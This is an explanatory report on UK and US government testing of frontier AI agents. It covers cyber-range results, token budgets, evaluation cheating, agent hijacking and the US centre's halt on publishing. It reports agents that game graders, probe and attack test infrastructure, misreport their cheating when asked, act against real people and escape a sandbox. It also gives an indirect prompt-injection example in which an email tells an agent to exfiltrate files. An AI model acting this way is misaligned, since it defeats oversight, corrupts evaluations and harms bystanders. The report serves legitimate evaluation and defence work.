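AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a free framework that it released in 2024 and that METR and the US centre also use. Inspect handles the prompts, the agent's tools, long exchanges and the scoring, which can include marking by another model. Researchers can also use it to isolate an agent and choose which websites it may reach. Sharing a framework makes it easier for the three bodies to check each other's work, but a fault in Inspect could affect them all.

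Every run leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote, which commands it gave and what came back. Evaluators need transcripts to interpret scores, because an agent that refuses to attack the target gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI researchers examined 6,390 transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty use of tools. Each transcript can run to dozens of pages, and nobody can read them all carefully, so AISI has built free software to help. AISI describes Inspect Scout as a tool for analysing transcripts. Transect, from October 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, find the parts that need a closer look and check their interpretation against the transcript.

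### The results from December 2025 to July 2026

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cyber challenges about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level challenge. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

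In March 2026 AISI published a study of seven models on its two ranges, and none completed either range. The best model before April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones" over ten attempts. A partial attack can still do damage, but an agent that stops halfway needs a skilled person to take over, which limits who could use it.

That changed in April, when AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available for testing. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office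 systems it had to get through first.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. In an evaluation AISI published on 30 April, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that AISI attributed such results partly to general improvements in programming and autonomy. If that is right, developers can make a model better at cyber-attacks without intending to, by training it to program better.

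In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The post also reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, compared with two in AISI's April evaluation.

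Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores, so a difference of one successful run means little. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for six. The true success rates of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on "The Last Ones" may therefore be closer than their scores. The stronger evidence is that models went from never finishing a range to finishing one repeatedly, and that two developers reached that point in the same month.

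In July AISI and the US centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. As of late October 2026, AISI had not published a dedicated cyber capability assessment of any newer model. A September post on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined what the agent chose to do in simulations rather than its cyber capability. AISI's best-known results on cyber capability therefore describe the models of spring 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

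### How fast the length of cyber tasks is growing

AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks using a method from METR, and in May 2026 it focused on the 80% success level. It had timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

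In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier eight-month rate. The newer estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The two rates are only roughly comparable, though, because the trend in the December report starts in early 2023, while the newer one starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

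Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not say whether they were outliers or the start of a steeper trend, and its test could hardly settle the question because AISI, like METR, had run short of hard tasks. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit.

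METR's data give some support to AISI's results. AISI calculated from them that 80% horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two bodies use different tasks, so their agreement doesn't depend on one set of tasks. But they use the same method, so both rely on doubtful figures for how long people take to do long tasks.

### The effect of the compute budget

AISI deliberately keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens, which is low for a modern agent. Without a limit, success rates on the challenges become so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A fixed limit also lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Because the limit is low, however, the published horizons understate what the agents can do.

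AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the same recent model's performance on the same kind of cyber task under different token limits. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the model's 80% horizon about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which would take about a year of new models at one doubling every 4.7 months. A reader who takes the figure measured under the lower limit as the model's real ability could therefore underestimate it by about a year of progress. For the strongest models in the study, raising the limit lengthened the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

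A low token limit understates agents' abilities most on the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, both in its own tasks and in METR's software tasks. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no AI could do it.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports early results from a joint study with Irregular, another organisation that runs cyber evaluations. Older models tended to level off as the budget grew, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Models from November 2025 onward kept improving, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks in the study only when the budget rose from ten million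 tokens to 50 million. The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the budget too. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. In the study with Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 60% to 70% may take far more tokens than going from 10% to 20%. Extra tokens also don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Agents seem to gain most on tasks where they can check their own work, such as hacking, where they can tell whether an attack has worked.

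Money is less of an obstacle than the token counts suggest. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 95 challenges would come to less than $5,000 per model, which AISI and many criminals can afford easily or at least manage. McFadyen and colleagues argue that tests with low budgets are still informative because they show what attackers with few resources could do, but at these prices even a poor attacker can afford much more than 2.5 million tokens.

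McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish performance as a curve across different token budgets, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", the final score is a minimum. AISI has since begun to test leading models at several budgets. It had earlier given GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only ten million tokens per attempt on the cyber range. The smaller budget could explain part of the gap between them and the 2026 models, although older models generally gain less from a bigger budget.

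### Agents that cheat

Tests underestimate an agent's ability when its budget is small and overestimate it when the agent cheats. Cheating includes the "reward hacks" that METR looks for in its own tests. For example, an agent might find the flag in a solution published online, so its success wouldn't show that it can hack.

In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and is a shortcut that the task should not allow. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but every model it checked tried to in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6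 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer, and attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on. In one case AISI had set up a task wrongly, and it couldn't be solved. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system, and has since tightened its security.

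More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI takes this as a sign that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's capability does. That is plausible, but the five models above come from only two companies, which is little evidence for a general rule. A more capable agent may still cheat in ways that are harder to spot and do more harm.

The US centre had found the same problem in late 2025, when it was still called CAISI. Two of its researchers, Hamin and Edelman, searched the records of tests it had already run. Their *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* distinguishes two ways of cheating. In "solution contamination" the agent finds information that gives the answer away. In "grader gaming" it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. One test asked agents to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding, but the scoring program checked only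 whether the server had stopped. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server by sending it endless random data. That might satisfy a real attacker, but it doesn't show whether the agent could exploit the flaw.

Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's tests. It accounted for 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit known software flaws. These figures can't be compared with AISI's 7.8% to 14.1%, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted runs in which cheating produced the solution. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models it checked for guessing on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task description, but none guessed right.

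To find cheating, AISI has a language model read the whole transcript and flag suspicious actions. Its researchers adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used known cases of cheating to estimate how many it misses. It does miss some, so the published rates of cheating are minimums. For every capability evaluation that AISI publishes, people also review the transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results. AISI knows of no cheating that has done so, but the reviews can't rule out cheating that the reviewers failed to recognise.

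Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. It often contained nothing about the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. How closely AISI can examine an agent also depends on the access the developer gives it. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

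The US centre built its detection system on Inspect. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that several AI reviewers receive each transcript, a list of known tricks and the intended solution, then rate their confidence that the agent cheated. The centre averages these ratings, and its staff confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. The intended solution helps a great deal, because flags can be hidden in so many ways that a reviewer without it may mistake legitimate work for cheating.

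When the centre finds that a run broke the rules, it can discard the run or mark it as a failure. It also tries to prevent cheating. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it decided to run coding tests without internet access, and to let agents in cyber tests go online only to install software and visit approved sites. It rewrote its instructions too, after noticing that it had never told agents not to look up the flags on Cybench, so some of the behaviour it had counted as cheating broke no stated rule.

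Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet constantly, but leaving it on gives the agent more ways to cheat and do harm. For a July 2026 exercise on its cyber ranges, AISI left internet access on to see what the agents could really do, and some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Checking for cheating also takes time, and some results are unusable even after it. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was significantly affected by cheating, as an example of how cheating can slow down testing or even invalidate it. Developers now release models every few weeks, and an outside tester may have only a few days before a release to go through thousands of pages of transcripts.

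### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI's ranges are easier targets than many real networks. Nobody is defending them, and they lack much of the security software that a large company would normally have. An agent also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so on "The Last Ones" it can try again after a clumsy attempt. In a real company, a clumsy attempt at the third step might lead the security team to disconnect the machine, which would end the attack.

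For this reason AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them. It did not claim that the model could defeat a well-defended network. The finding is still serious, because many small businesses, schools and local authorities have weak defences.

In these tests, low token limits and a simple scaffold make agents look weaker than they are, while the lack of defenders makes a real attack look easier than it would be. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A failure on a range is weak evidence of safety, since the agent might succeed with a higher token limit, as happened with "The Last Ones". A success shows that the agent can carry out this kind of attack, but not how likely the attack would be to work against a particular bank or hospital.

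Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the damage also depends on who uses them, how well the targets are defended and what the developer blocks.

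The public versions of leading models usually have filters against dangerous cyber requests. In the July exercise, AISI tested the agents with these filters switched off, which developers allow it to do as a trusted partner. The results show what a model could do for someone who got past the filters. They also suggest what people may soon be able to do with open-weight models, which can be downloaded and run without the developer's filters. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

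AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and defenders that respond to attacks. It wants these ranges to be more realistic, but it also needs them to measure progress, because the strongest models can already finish the undefended ranges, which will soon be too easy to show which of two good agents is better. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also conclude that tests probably need active defenders. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. To compare two models fairly, AISI would have to test them against equally skilled defenders, which is easier to arrange with software than with people.

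## The US centre's tests of agents, and the halt in publishing them

The testing centre at NIST published a study of agent hijacking in January 2025. Hijacking is an attack on the agent, whereas in AISI's cyber tests the agent is the attacker. The centre has since compared Chinese models with American ones, mainly on cyber skill and in some cases on resistance to hijacking. The latest of these assessments dates from July 2026, and by November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

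### How an attacker hijacks an agent

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails. One email, from a stranger, looks like an ordinary note about a meeting but contains an instruction for the agent to send the worker's files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it without guessing a password or breaking into a computer, and the worker may see only a normal summary.

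Hijacking is possible because a language model usually receives the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the stranger's email as a single input, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Older software has had similar weaknesses where it failed to keep trusted instructions separate from outside data. Researchers also call the attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never communicates with the agent directly.

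The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, studied the problem with AgentDojo, a free test environment from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across an attack while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which was among the models most resistant to attacks on AgentDojo.

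The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The centre's staff and testers from AISI then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

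The model was the same in both tests, so the low first score showed only that it could resist old attacks. A developer can train a model against public attacks, but a determined attacker will look for new ones. Anyone who tests only with a fixed list of attacks may wrongly conclude that models are getting safer when they have only learned to resist the attacks on that list.

### What an average hides

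The centre also looked separately at five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
- send a stranger a login code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied a great deal between tasks. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could give an attacker access to the whole computer. Attempts to steal files succeeded much less often, though a single success would do serious damage. The average gives the attack that sends a harmless email as much weight as either of these. An agent that always sent the email and never ran the program would have the same average over those two tasks as one that did the reverse, but the first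 agent would be far safer.

Testing an attack only once can also make an agent look safer than it is, because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. When the centre repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, each would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 attempts. But the average reached only 80%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. Repetition matters most where an attacker can easily retry, as with email.

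The study's percentages are out of date because they come from one model that is now two years old. The centre's improvements to the AgentDojo test have lasted longer. It fixed faults in the test, added more dangerous attacker tasks, connected it to AISI's Inspect framework and released the improved version for others to use.

About a year later the centre helped analyse a much larger exercise, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. The differences between models are more useful to someone choosing an agent. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others,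 and more capable models were not always more resistant.

Some attacks worked on several models and in several kinds of task. Attacks that defeated a resistant model were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against the best-protected model and then use it widely. Several developers took part in the research. The centre was to receive data from the competition, including the participants' strategies, to use in its own tests.

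### The comparisons with Chinese models

The centre's best-known assessments of particular models concern Chinese ones. It can run open-weight models on its own servers without asking the developer. In September 2025 it published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents running on these models were easier to hijack into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and handing over login details than agents running on leading American models. It assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after that model's release in November, and found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber skill and mathematics.

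In May 2026, CAISI concluded in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) that this newer model was about eight months behind the best American ones. The estimate is based on nine sets of tasks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, the centre used item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams that Nguyen and Fithian also applied to METR's data. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, if DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

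DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the American models on high-school mathematics competitions. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which agents rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Models can't have been trained on unpublished questions, which is a good reason to trust PortBench more, but outsiders can't check that the test is fair. The centre did commit to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

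The May evaluation reported nothing on hijacking, but CAISI's next one, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), did. It used HijackEval, a private test with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The centre tried 31 publicly available attacks against each model, chose the most effective for each combination of goal and route, and tested those on new cases. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. The centre then used an automated system that invents attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

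This was a better result than DeepSeek's in 2025, but the adaptive test covered only one attacker goal and one route, with five runs per model. The comparison with American models was also uneven, because the centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the American models through online services, with any extra filters their developers had added. The centre warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results. The comparison is realistic for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no protection of its own, but it doesn't show which model is more resistant by itself.

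For the cyber comparison, by contrast, the centre tested versions of the American models with the outer filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. AISI and CAISI did the same in July when they tested Moonshot's new model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table below combines the scores from the three assessments. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges. In ExploitBench, agents get 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and have to turn each into as powerful an attack as they can. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated company network.

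| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench | Average steps on "The Last Ones" (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimated from part of the set) | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21% in CAISI's test, 24% in the joint test | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48% | 38% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 41% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 66% | 57% | – |
| Strongest US models in the joint test, on average | – | – | 28.5 |

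GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench show that a gap of two or three points between models means little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is much larger, and clearest at the last stage of an attack, which is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On the simulated network, however, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. That is weak evidence, but a real attacker may need only one success. Mythos Preview, whose results AISI reported in April, was the first model to complete every step, and Kimi K3 was about three months behind it by that measure. Kimi K3's average progress was roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

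AISI and the centre called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the model's parameters, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of the model's overall cyber skill on ExploitBench alone, and they did not test hijacking. Testing without filters is the right way to compare the technology, but the American lead is smaller than the table suggests for a criminal who pays for an ordinary account. That person gets the filtered American model, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of the tests.

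GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals, so even a good score for safeguards would offer limited reassurance.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's estimate of a gap of four to seven months comes from a separate study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It identifies the earlier closed models whose results GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each matched, and counts the months between releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there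 than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The short tasks had AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, but the same pairs of models matched when AISI raised the limit to 50 million. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not look for ways to improve their performance. It also gives less weight to its few simulated networks.

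The centre's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is compatible with AISI's figure of five months, because the centre measured ability across five fields and AISI measured only cyber skill. Both put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skill. This agreement is useful because AISI, unlike the centre, has no duty to promote American industry. The centre also published findings unfavourable to American companies, for instance that in five of seven comparisons DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the American model closest to it in ability and price.

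The gap matters because companies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can download an equally capable open model and run it without monitoring. The open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

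If a gap of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against that kind of forecast because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump in April, which open models might take longer to repeat. The AISI blog listed no new measurement of the gap by late October, and the American centre has published no later model assessment that would supply one.

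### The agreements with American developers

The centre knows far more about American models than it has published. In 2024 it signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Late that year, the centre and AISI jointly published pre-deployment evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let the centre test models before and after release and do related research with the companies. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The centre then had agreements with five of the most important American developers, more than ever before.

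The public sees little of what these agreements produce. The centre's 2026 assessments include American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The American models' scores do show that the agreements work, since the centre could hardly have tested Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 without their outer filters unless the developers had cooperated. But readers can't tell from the scores whether the centre found a serious fault before a release, or whether the developer fixed it.

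Even the terms of the centre's testing agreements have become harder to find. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the centre had removed documents about the agreements and asked why it had done so (Khanna, 2026).

The White House has also kept its testing rules secret. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government still refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National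 Cyber Director, the White House office that had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI.

### Two directors in four months

The centre's leadership was unstable throughout this period. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the post after four days. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reports that the government fired Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, describes a change of plan instead. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models.

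Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In his letter, Khanna treats Fall's departure as another removal by the White House. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

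### What stopped in June, and what did not

Amrith Ramkumar first reported a restriction in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026, writing, on the basis of unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who had ordered it. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that the instruction covered reports on the capabilities of leading models.

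Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. It invites companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. It also sets up a secret process for measuring the models' cyber skills, and assigns it to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. Some officials complained that this new group would repeat work the centre was already doing. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

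The centre still published some work during the pause. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to the release page from NIST (2026), and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. Both models are Chinese, so either the instruction covered only American models or officials made exceptions. The centre has also continued to issue written guidance, including advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

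NIST's list of AI news, as of 5 December, includes no further model assessments. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, but it is consistent with the Associated Press report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That report is too broad if "research" includes guidance. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the centre published no new model assessments after July but continued to publish advice on how others should test and secure AI.

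In his AI Action Plan, Trump told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views or censor their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna objected that the latest assessments no longer covered this. The pause in June can't be the original cause of the omission, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May had already left the subject out, more than a month before the reported instruction. NIST says foreign influence through such models is still part of the centre's job.

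Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a particular system could help attackers, and the NSA may know things about the targets that it can't publish. These are weaker reasons to withhold overall scores. AISI published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring without explaining how to repeat the attacks, and the centre published scores for both models in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

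### The questions from Congress

Congress's questions about the halt began before August, the date the Associated Press gives. On 26 June Ted Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published results help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe products.

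In a letter dated 3 August, five senators asked more broadly which agencies judge the risks of AI models, by what standards, and whether independent experts can take part (U.S. Senate, 2026). The letter was mainly about the government's power over releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The department cited a security concern that it did not disclose at the time, and lifted the last restrictions 18 days after the order. Anthropic and its customers had no published test result to help them judge whether the order was reasonable.

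Khanna followed with a letter on 13 August, asking why officials had blocked the centre's reports and setting a deadline of 1 September for an answer. Khanna also cited an incident that month in which Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox and reached the open internet during tests by outside researchers. The centre had no permanent director at the time.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration began to change who supervises the centre's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to that report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run it when he reportedly told it to stop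 publishing. A White House official said the move was due to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

In November the Associated Press described a less definite arrangement of informal reporting, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, but neither shows how much of the work the White House now directs.

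Critics fear that the White House would tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions. The centre has never been independent of the president, since the commerce secretary sits in the cabinet. But an agency inside NIST works among scientists whose reputation depends on accurate measurement. Under the new arrangement, its senior staff would answer to officials who also negotiate with companies over when they may release a model. An embarrassing test result could make those negotiations harder, and fewer people would be in a position to insist on publishing it.

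The case for the move is that the centre has been weak where it was. Its budget is small, and the June order gave a central part of its field to other agencies. Staff who work beside the president's advisers might get their warnings to people who can act on them, even if the public never reads those warnings. The centre might also get more money. Kratsios has told Congress that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. OpenAI has also called for more money and support for the centre, although it is one of the companies that the centre tests.

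More staff and better access would let the centre learn more, but would not make it publish more. The White House offices that paused its reports would now supervise its senior officials, which is a reason to doubt that they will lift the pause. Obernolte's proposal could make the centre more secure than an informal arrangement would, but a law would protect its findings only if it also specified who decides whether to publish them.

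## The UK institute's tests of agents that exceed their instructions, and its July 2026 accident

The American centre's published tests mostly measure what agents can do and how easily an attacker can hijack them. AISI also runs behaviour tests that give agents a chance to exceed their instructions. In July 2026 this happened unplanned in one of its cyber tests, when agents tried to deceive and attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

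### How to build a behaviour test

Testers start with a task that an agent might get at work, such as debugging an experiment or checking a network for weaknesses. They then add an opportunity to overstep, such as internet access broader than the task requires. The instructions must not ask the agent to take the opportunity, because the test would then measure obedience. The instructions must also make the limits of the task reasonably clear, or the testers can't fairly say that the agent overstepped.

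Testers need many runs to catch a model that rarely oversteps. If it does so in 1% of runs, testers who stop after 50 have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They also need varied scenarios, since a model may behave well in an office scenario and badly on a simulated network.

Scoring these tests is harder than scoring a capture-the-flag challenge, because someone has to read the transcript and decide whether the agent exceeded its instructions or only considered doing so. The model's written reasoning can help, if the developer lets the testers see it.

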